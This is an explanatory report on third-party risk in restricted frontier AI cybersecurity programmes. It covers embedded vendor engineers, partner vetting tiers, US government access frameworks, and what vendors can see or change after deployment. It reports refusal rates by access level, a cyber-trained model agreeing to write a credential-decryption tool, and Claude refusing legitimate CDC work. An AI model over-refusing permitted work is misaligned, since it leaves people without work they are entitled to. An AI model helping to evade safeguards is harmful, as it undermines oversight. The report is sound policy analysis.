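# Third-party risk in restricted frontier AI programmes with embedded vendor engineers

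## Restricted access, embedded engineers and third-party risk

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) offer their most capable models only through restricted-access programmes, which are open to organisations that the developer, and sometimes a government, has approved. In some cases the developer also sends its own engineers to work inside the customer's organisation, where they install the model and adapt it to the customer's systems. The customer then relies on an outside company for the tool, for permission to use it and for some of the people who keep it working. The danger of relying on suppliers is usually called third-party risk. Banks in particular have long experience of managing it, but only part of that experience applies to AI.

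Early in June 2026 the Financial Times reported that about six engineers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, were working inside the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. Their job was to help the agency use and adapt Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had kept it from general release. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* says the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers helped with live operations. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which a few months earlier had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier that endangers national security systems. On 12 June the government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both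 models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Later that month some NSA analysts learned that they were losing Mythos 5, according to two anonymous people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One of them thought the agency might keep earlier versions. By 27 June the government had let Anthropic restore access for selected organisations, as Moon reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

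### The model and where it runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists mainly of a file of many billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns questions into useful answers. Developers guard this file closely because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and can also retrain it to remove any restraints the developer built in.

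Most customers never hold a copy of the model. They use a hosted version, sending requests over a network to computers belonging to the vendor or a cloud provider, which run the model and return only the answer. On the evening of 12 June, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The thirty-sixth request got a normal reply, but the next one returned an error message recommending a different model, although nothing on his own machine had changed.

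The alternative is a customer-side deployment, in which the model runs inside an environment that the customer controls, such as a classified network. Here the vendor cannot cut off service simply by refusing requests. But hosting the model does not determine who owns the weights, who supplies updates or what the contract allows, and a customer with a working copy may still need the vendor for the next one. The developer may also be unable to get the model back. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, urge developers to be especially wary of irreversible access, and their main example is weights that outsiders can download. Customers may want a copy for the same reason, since access that the vendor can withdraw is less dependable for anyone who has built their work on it, even if it is safer for the vendor and perhaps for the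 public.

### Engineers on the customer's premises

An embedded engineer is a vendor employee who works inside the customer's organisation to install, adapt and run the model. The industry term, "forward deployed engineer", comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, governments and large firms. The military wording had some basis in fact, as early Palantir staff often worked at forward operating bases and on ships, according to Fourth Age's *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* Fourth Age sells services around Palantir's software, however, and has an interest in promoting this story. Its article dates the title to about two decades ago. *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, an investor's account (Hollands, 2026), dates it to 2011, when Palantir renamed its solutions and integration engineers, who until then had fairly low status.

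The practice is much older than the title. Two IBM engineers stayed full-time in Columbia University's machine room from 1969 to 1980, for as long as its IBM 360/91 computer was there (da Cruz, *IBM 360 Customer Engineers*, 2001). Other IBM staff, the systems engineers, wrote programs for customers, apparently far more than the company realised. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Arch McGill* (1985), McGill, a former IBM executive, and his interviewer Burton Grad, who had also worked there, recalled internal studies that put programming at under 5% of the systems engineers' effort in the field. McGill thought the true figure was 50%, and Grad thought it was at least that. IBM nevertheless planned on the low figure when, at the end of the 1960s, it began to charge separately for software and services that it had previously given away with the hardware. After an outcry, IBM agreed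 to provide some free support during a transition.

Two men's memories some sixteen years later are weak evidence for an exact percentage, but the general pattern is plausible. Work that a supplier's staff do informally on site tends to go unrecorded until it stops, and a customer who has never measured that work cannot say how much losing it would matter.

Fourth Age distinguishes the modern role from consulting by the engineer's responsibilities. A consultant may hand over a strategy or write software to somebody else's specification, whereas an embedded engineer is responsible for the result and stays to correct the system when it goes wrong. The engineer also reports the product's shortcomings to the vendor's developers, who improve it for all their customers. This reporting gives the customer a better product, but it also gives the vendor knowledge of how the customer works.

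AI companies adopted the role of forward deployed engineer because capable models proved hard to connect to a company's own data and older systems. Advertisements for the role between January and August 2026 rose by more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025, against 13% for technology jobs in general (Fore, *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, 2026). An increase that large usually means the starting number was small, but the employers now include Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to place engineers with customers (OpenAI, 2026). Two acquisitions soon brought its number of engineers into the hundreds (Axios, *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026).

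### Third-party risk and the customer's three dependencies

Third-party risk is the chance that a supplier's failure, breach, decision or legal position will harm an organisation. If a bank pays another firm to run its payments and that firm's computers fail on payday, the bank's customers go without their wages and blame the bank. The payment firm probably rents its computers from a cloud company, which makes the cloud company the bank's fourth party, or supplier's supplier. The bank usually has no contract with this company and may never have heard of it. Some of the payment firm's technicians may also have privileged access to the bank's own systems, meaning rights beyond those of an ordinary user, such as changing configurations, reading logs or granting access to other people. Technicians can use these rights to make repairs, but a thief who steals a technician's password can use them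 too.

An AI vendor poses most of the same risks as the payment firm. The model can go down, its cloud provider can fail, and an engineer's account can be compromised. The bank's usual defences (a contract with penalties, a right to audit, narrow permissions, and a plan for moving the work elsewhere) are still the sensible place to start. The difference is that a customer in a restricted-access programme, with the vendor's engineers on site, depends on one supplier in three ways at once.

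A customer that uses a hosted model depends on a system it does not control. The vendor decides when to retire a version and how strictly the safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or report certain requests) respond. The customer sees only the model's answers and has to infer how the rest of the system works.

A customer in a restricted programme depends on terms that others can change, including the price, the usage policy (the contract's list of forbidden uses) and the rules on who may belong to the programme. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense began over such terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use the Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. Some defence officials concluded that Anthropic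 might not be available when the military needed it, which Anthropic denies. Governments can also change the terms, and the government order of 12 June affected customers who had no dispute with anyone.

The customer also depends on staff it does not employ. An embedded engineer may work in the customer's office for a year, but the vendor pays the engineer's salary and decides on the next posting. These engineers routinely handle sensitive material. Palantir's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Software Engineer* describes building solutions on customers' "business-critical data". Legal restrictions can also stop an engineer from doing the work. By Anthropic's account, the June order covered the company's own foreign employees, so a foreign engineer could have lost access to the model he or she was there to install.

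These dependencies make one another worse. The better an engineer fits a model to the customer's systems, the more useful the model becomes and the harder it is to replace. If the vendor withdraws, by choice or not, the customer may lose the model and the people who understood the installation in the same week. A bank that loses its payment firm, by contrast, has at least a fair chance of hiring someone who has run a similar system.

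### Where the comparison with a bank breaks down

An auditor can check that payment software meets its specification, for example that a hundred pounds leaving one account arrives in another, once. Nobody can write down in advance every correct answer to a request such as "find the weaknesses in this network". The customer can only test samples, and a new version of a model may do just as well on those samples but behave differently elsewhere. Developers have much the same problem. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, points out that developers concede that many of their own tests are stand-ins for real use, and that a good score is not the same as value in a working operation. A contract can promise that a model will be available 99.9% of the time, but it is much harder to draft a clause promising that the model will continue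 to respond to such requests in the same way.

Substitutes are also scarce, though how scarce is disputed. The NSA was using Mythos in April while its parent department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security, which suggests that somebody in the agency thought the alternatives were worse. But in June more than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* describes their letter. The signatories wanted the government to lift the June order, and the case for export controls is weaker if a model has rivals. They also argued that it was dangerous to take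 the best defensive tools away from defenders, which is in some tension with their claim that other models are as good. Each point may be true of different customers. A security firm that already runs several models can switch quickly, but an agency cannot, however good the rival is, if it has to clear each new supplier for secret work and has had one model adapted to its own purposes.

In a restricted-access programme the vendor chooses its customers, whereas a bank can choose its payment firm from companies that want its business. Anthropic at first admitted about 40 organisations to Mythos and named only 12 of them, according to Axios, and it later widened the group to roughly 150. Membership can matter more than the customer's size or importance. Defense One reports that a US official told a journalist at The Economist that the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to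 test them, lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing. A customer anxious to keep its place will probably hesitate to insist on audit rights or a long notice period.

### How structured access developed

AI developers have released models in stages since at least 2019, when OpenAI did so with GPT-2, an early language model. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, expected that people could use the technology for disinformation within a year or two. OpenAI therefore shared GPT-2 early with selected partners and published it in stages, so that people had time to study each version before the next. Staged release could do little more than provide that time, because others could copy each published version, and OpenAI had published the whole model by the end of the year. With GPT-3, in 2020,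 the company kept the weights to itself and let approved users send requests over a network.

Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper *Structured Access* turned this practice into a general proposal. Earlier debate had mostly concerned what information developers should publish. Shevlane argued that a model is also a tool, which people can use without possessing it. The developer can then permit safe uses, block dangerous ones and prevent users from modifying the system. These controls work best when the model runs in the cloud. The proposal addresses the danger that users pose to others, but it also creates a risk for users, who must trust the developer to maintain their access.

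Kembery and Reed took up part of that second problem two years later. They define an access style as a way of using a model, such as chatting with it, retraining it on new data (fine-tuning) or inspecting its weights. A developer's access regime is the set of styles it grants to different groups. For example, a developer might give a government safety institute the weights, let trusted researchers fine-tune the model and offer the public a chat window. They found that companies' decisions about access were often "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, referred to limiting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining what made a party trusted.

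As a remedy, they proposed that each developer publish a policy requiring tests of what a model can do under each access style and an assessment of each group of users. The policy would also state beforehand the conditions for granting or revoking access. One of their reasons was that governments and firms that rely on a model need to know what access they can expect in future, and that a developer withdrawing access should consider how to lighten the burden on those who lose it. The proposal has not been tried, and a vendor's promise would not bind a government. By the middle of 2026, RUSI found that developers were still setting their own rules case by case. It asked who draws up the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those denied access.

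## How partners are vetted and what they may do with the model

Some of the answers RUSI wanted are now public. By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published their tiers for cybersecurity work and described much of the evidence they expect from applicants, though they reached this point in different ways.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave organisations it had chosen access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others also got access (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June the company added about 150 more from over fifteen countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), bringing the total to roughly 200.

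OpenAI had started two months earlier by checking who was making requests. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer who means to fix the code or from someone who means to attack it, and the wording does not show which. A filter based only on wording will therefore obstruct legitimate work. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, verifies thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

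The two schemes have since grown alike. OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers in August, and on 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers to applicants and said it would move Glasswing's members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the Daybreak overview from OpenAI give these terms:

| Tier | Who may apply | Permitted work | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit on users; decision in about two days |
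| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | 75 users; decision in about two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 users; no target date; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, checking repairs | Fewer refusals on some general models; no cyber-trained models |
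| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, controlled research on flaws | GPT-5.6 Cyber for all members; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

### From application to working access

Organisations could not initially apply to join Glasswing. Anthropic looked for those whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and for most of the June intake it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Other organisations could only ask to be included, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of private lobbying. Today an owner or administrator of the organisation's account submits a single application through Anthropic's verification website, describing what the security team does and how it will use the model. An applicant that qualifies only for a lower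 tier receives that tier while the review continues. Applicants that Anthropic turns down may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also reviews the second application.

Both vendors then ask for proof of identity. Anthropic asks individuals for an original passport or similar document, and sometimes for a live photograph. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Individuals who apply to OpenAI need a paid account and a hardware security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. OpenAI switches off passwords and ordinary e-mail recovery on these accounts, so a member who loses every key may never get back in. For organisations, the first question in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* is whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one.

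The applicant must also show that a thief could not easily use its access. For Defense Access, an organisation attests that its staff sign in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks on staff, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for most of this, but its software enforces some of the settings and keeps a workspace (a separate area within the customer's account) inactive until they are correct.

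Red Team Access also requires a record of past work. A company with its own team of testers can show a recognised security certificate or a scheme that has, for at least a year, paid outsiders to report flaws. It must also name the team and its leader, state the team's approximate size, and offer evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. An established testing firm can point to public credit for a flaw it discovered. A smaller firm without such credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. These requirements are a sensible way to check that applicants are professionals, but they exclude competent firms in their first year. They also leave the vendor with a file on who tests each customer's defences, including those of governments, which would interest the people the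 programme is trying to keep out.

The approval an organisation needs depends on its declared purpose. Approval normally covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a separate approval for each service. Anthropic currently accepts two arrangements: either the firm's staff operate the model and give clients finished work that they have reviewed, or clients use a defensive product that gives them no way to direct the model. Anthropic does not yet approve products in which clients write their own requests. OpenAI forbids members from reselling Daybreak or building it into a service for others, and directs firms with such plans to a separate partner programme.

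This matters even to customers that never apply to the programme. If a bank hires a testing firm, Anthropic wants the firm itself to apply. Even if the bank is a member, its membership does not cover the firm's staff. Anthropic then becomes the bank's fourth party. If the firm loses its place in the programme, the bank will get a poorer test and may never learn why.

Each application comes with an agreement on how the model may be used. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, physical damage, extortion and interference in elections in every tier. OpenAI allows work only on systems that the member owns or has explicit permission to test. OpenAI also warns that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

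After approval, an administrator at the customer still has to switch on the new permissions for a particular group of staff or a particular workspace. In Anthropic's upper tiers, every administrator counts towards the limit on users, and if the organisation exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down. A red team of 75 could therefore lose its access by promoting an outside colleague to administrator. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and an organisation using GPT-6 Cyber through its own programs must also register the network addresses from which it will send requests.

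The cloud provider can also limit access. Anthropic's programme normally requires that people be able to review warnings from its automatic monitors, but Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service through which many companies buy AI models, does not yet support this. Only organisations with an exemption from data retention can currently use the programme there. A customer that runs all its systems on Amazon may therefore have to wait even if it meets every other requirement.

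### Records, reports and prices

The vendor keeps a record of what the partner does with the model in exchange for looser safeguards. Anthropic retains requests and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some customers already have a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic stores nothing, and eligible members may keep it for Mythos 5.2, the current version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a forthcoming system that would monitor records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI does not include zero retention in Daybreak and negotiates it separately.

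Thirty days of requests and answers from a team looking for flaws in its employer's systems may amount to a list of unrepaired weaknesses. The vendor has a good reason to keep these records, since it needs them to reconstruct a slow attack. But a partner should treat them as some of its most sensitive data and ask who can read them.

Anthropic's announced reporting duties for Glasswing were lighter. Partners would share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which repairs it could disclose. By early June it was reporting that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. That figure came from the company that ran the programme and sold the model, and it counts discoveries, which are much easier to make than repairs.

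Cost was not much of an obstacle at the start. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, after which Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. A job that reads ten million tokens and writes one million would have cost $375 with Mythos Preview and costs $120 at the starting price of Mythos 5.2. OpenAI launched its programme with $10 million in credits for teams that secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and set aside a further $35 million in credits in August. For a bank or a software company, the model probably costs less than the wages of the people needed to check its findings.

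### How one model can have two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells the same underlying model to vetted customers as Mythos 5.2 and to the public as Fable 5.2. It can do this because it does not have to build every restraint into the weights. Training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and the model keeps that training wherever it runs. The vendor can also add classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. It can apply one set of classifiers to the public and another to an approved account without retraining the model.

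The first public version, Fable 5, redirected questions about certain high-risk subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately cautious and that some legitimate security work would also be redirected. For most purposes, a user would hardly notice the difference. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks that trigger the public model's safeguards. The gap would be far larger for someone who works entirely on the restricted subjects.

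A model's willingness to carry out cyber requests can depend heavily on its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an August test of how often the company's models would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting round a login. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue access, which removes the outer filters, the same model still completed only 2.0%, because it had learned to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained separately to carry out more of these requests, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test and chose requests that models tend to refuse, so Blue is probably more useful in everyday defence than its 2.0% suggests. Although more willing, the cyber version did worse than the ordinary one in another OpenAI test, which covered finding and reporting flaws, apparently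 because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

One published example is a request for a tool to bypass the password store on an Apple computer and decrypt Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help, while three other combinations of model and access level refused. A thief might make the same request, so a vendor that has removed most refusals relies mainly on knowing who its customers are and monitoring what they do to prevent misuse.

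Anthropic has since added a way to share the model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. Since August, its Claude Security product, which checks a company's code, has been able to run on Mythos 5. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask for an exploit. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user can receive only a particular kind of output. This is a good compromise for a software company that wants its code checked, but it is less useful to a red team, whose work consists of trying things that nobody has turned into a product.

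A customer that loses its place in the programme can still use the public version of the model, which has the same knowledge but will refuse the work the customer joined to do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting frequent refusals from the leading models in the summer. Upgrading to a newer model can also bring back the standard restrictions. In late November, a Blue member who moved from GPT-6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.2 Sol returned to the standard safeguards, because OpenAI relaxed them on that model only for Red members. OpenAI's newest cyber-trained model was GPT-6 Cyber, and its list of supported models did not include a GPT-6.2 version.

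### The government's list of trusted partners

Until the summer of 2026, the vendors decided which partners to admit. The US government's formal role began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. He told officials to design a voluntary framework for the models most capable of cyberattack, which the order calls "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA would use a classified test to decide which models qualified. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. Under the order, none of this authorises a compulsory licence.

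In practice the choice soon narrowed. Ten days later, the order on foreign nationals led Anthropic to disable its newest models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). In July CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily.

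The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) treats this denial as contradicting the facts. However, the official was talking about releases, while CNBC's sources were talking about partner lists, so both could be right. But "voluntary" has a limited meaning here, because the June suspension had already shown developers how thoroughly the government could disrupt a release under other laws, and a company deciding whether to cooperate had good reason to take that into account.

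Officials presented the finished framework to a small group of companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it excludes open models and covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, without clearly defining those abilities or risks. It was unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether a foreign government could be one. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that companies working on open models were unsure whether they could submit them voluntarily. Some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

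Keeping the classified test secret is easy to defend, since publishing it would help developers train their models to stay under the threshold. Hiding the rules for becoming a trusted partner is harder to justify, because it is unclear what a list of partners would reveal to an enemy. Objections came from people who agree on little else. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wanted a civilian agency in charge. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, complained of "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing". Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from left and right was asking for publication. She argues that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones.

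Companies that wanted to join were in much the same position. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October, and added that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

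In July the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. A customer in its position has to meet the vendor's requirements, which it can read, and quite possibly undisclosed government requirements as well.

### The head start and the organisations left out

The main argument for restriction is that repairs take time. Attackers can use a model that finds flaws cheaply the day it goes on general sale, while defenders still have to write a repair, test it and persuade everyone to install it. Giving defenders the model first lets them do some of that work in advance. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program,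 in a line of code that automatic tests had run five million times. Developers had repaired both flaws before Anthropic described them publicly.

Restriction also makes users traceable. Users who have shown a passport and know that the vendor keeps records have more reason to follow the rules, and if they break them, investigators have somewhere to start. OpenAI concedes that its checks will not prevent all misuse, and Anthropic's did not prevent unauthorised access to Mythos. Imperfect checks still keep out most people who would misuse a model, but they are less worthwhile when they also keep out legitimate users.

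It is unclear how long the head start will last. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. One benchmark does not prove that Kimi K3 is as good at finding flaws, but a plan that depends on rivals being slow should probably assume the short end of any estimate.

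How exposed other organisations remain depends on what software they run. When an approved partner repairs a flaw in Linux or a web browser, a small hospital outside Glasswing benefits if it installs the update. It gets no such help with software written only for its own wards or with a badly designed network. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, described the programme at its launch as limited to a few major technology companies. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos at the time, at most one in a thousand of that number.

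But admitting more people would not have helped with everything. Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming, disclosing and repairing them. If the volunteers who maintain an open-source program already have more reports than they can read, another thousand organisations searching the same code will add to the backlog. That is a good reason to be slow in opening the model to everyone for searching widely used code. It hardly applies to a water company that wants to examine its own control systems, which nobody else is examining.

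The vendor's power to choose its partners is troubling even if it chooses honestly. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among Glasswing's launch partners, and their competitors had to wait. Anthropic also sells a security product. As Axios observed, selective access lets vendors earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals, and a company in that position will find it hard to tell caution from commercial advantage. Restriction also tends to give independent testers less access, while RUSI argues that outsiders need more access to find ways round a model's safeguards as it becomes more sophisticated.

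The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a good test of these arguments. It helps defend the government's civilian networks and advises the operators of power stations, hospitals and other essential services. In April, a bank, several technology companies and the NSA had access to Mythos, but CISA did not. It had gained access by June. That month's executive order told CISA's director to help others, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain security tools and, where appropriate, covered frontier models.

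CISA's late start exposes a weakness in the way Anthropic described its choices. The company looked for organisations whose own code could do great harm if it failed. CISA is important because of the warnings it gives to thousands of organisations that would never qualify themselves, and a test based on code will tend to miss a body of that kind. The late start does not show who caused the delay, since agencies can be slow to request a new tool and slower to approve one. Nor does it show that anybody suffered an attack that CISA would otherwise have stopped.

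The episode does not support releasing the model to everyone, though. CISA got access within about two months while Mythos remained restricted, so a better access list could have avoided the problem. If Anthropic or the government had published the list and the reasons for it in April, somebody would surely have asked why CISA was not on it.

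## What the vendor can see and change once the model is running

The model a vetted partner uses in December can behave differently from the version it tested in June, and the partner may not know who has read its requests in between. Whether the model can change and who can read the requests depend mostly on whose computers run the model.

Whoever runs a model may be able to read the customer's prompts (requests and any attached documents), replace the weights, alter the safeguards or system instructions, send a request to a different model from the one the customer named, and switch the service off. System instructions are text that goes in front of every request and tells the model how to behave, for example how long its answers should be. The table shows who holds these powers in three kinds of deployment. Its last row describes Claude Gov, the versions of Claude that Anthropic makes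 for American national security agencies.

| Deployment | Read prompts | Change weights | Change safeguards or system instructions | Reroute requests | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own service | Vendor, within its retention terms | Vendor | Vendor; the customer can add its own instructions | Vendor | Vendor |
| Cloud provider's platform | Cloud provider; the vendor where the terms allow it | Vendor supplies a new version and the cloud provider installs it | Both companies; the customer can add instructions and filters | Cloud provider; the vendor if it runs part of the service | Cloud provider; the vendor by withdrawing the model |
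| Customer-side deployment (Claude Gov) | The department and its contractors; Anthropic cannot | Anthropic trains a replacement; the department and the cloud provider test it before approval | Trained restraints change only with a new model; Anthropic cannot alter anything after delivery | The department and its contractors; Anthropic cannot | The department and its contractors; Anthropic cannot |

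When the model runs on the vendor's own service, the vendor holds all five powers, and only its contract and its own rules restrain it. Anthropic plans to move its monitoring to records on the customer's computers, but even if it does, it will presumably still decide what to monitor for.

A cloud platform splits these powers between the cloud provider and the model's vendor, and the split varies by platform. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, Amazon copies each vendor's model into separate accounts that Amazon runs, and the vendors cannot enter those accounts or see customers' prompts. Microsoft began selling Claude through its Foundry platform in November 2025 but left the models running on Anthropic's computers. Two customers who use Claude through different cloud platforms may therefore have different companies handling their requests.

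### Claude Gov on the Department of Defense's systems

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes custom models built on feedback from government users and available only to people who work in classified environments. The Department of Defense has used them since March 2025 through platforms that Anthropic's partners operate. Some of these platforms are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks.

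Most of what the public knows about the vendor's powers there comes from the lawsuits over the supply chain risk designation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out the undisputed technical facts. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, live monitoring that can intervene, and a usage policy.

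Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's behaviour. The usage policy is a purely contractual limit. It is looser than the commercial policy, allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but it has always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing either ban and no direct view of how the department uses the model. If an analyst tried to break the surveillance rule, the model might refuse because of its training, but the software would not alert Anthropic and nobody at the company could step in.

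According to a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, a deployed model is static and does not learn from use or degrade on its own. He says Anthropic cannot reach it to alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch it as a software company patches a program, so it has to train a new model to replace it. Ramasamy also says that the cloud provider and the department run security tests and their own evaluations before anyone approves a replacement for operational use. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback, but does not carry out or supervise the tests.

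"Undisputed" is a legal term here and does not mean that an independent engineer inspected the system. But the department controlled its own network and had a strong motive to win the lawsuit, so it would probably have produced evidence of real-time vendor access if it had any. On 17 March Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. In April Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks, as Newsday (2026) reported, and that it had no "kill switch", a phrase Axios' *Anthropic* used in its headline. The department later told the district court that real-time access was not its true concern.

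Even without access after delivery, the vendor still has influence because some of its choices are already in the weights. The D.C. Circuit emphasised this in its ruling of 25 September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a set of written principles. The court found that restrictions of this kind had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

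In one known case from 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose daily work involves dangerous pathogens. According to the district court, the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to correct the problem. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how Claude Gov behaves. But if a customer on an isolated network had the same problem and the cause lay in the model's training, the customer would have to wait for a new model or find a way around the refusals.

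A vendor can also learn about a deployment from people. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another of the department's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic could not read the prompts, so it had apparently learned of the operation some other way. Engineers working at the customer's site would be a more obvious source of such information.

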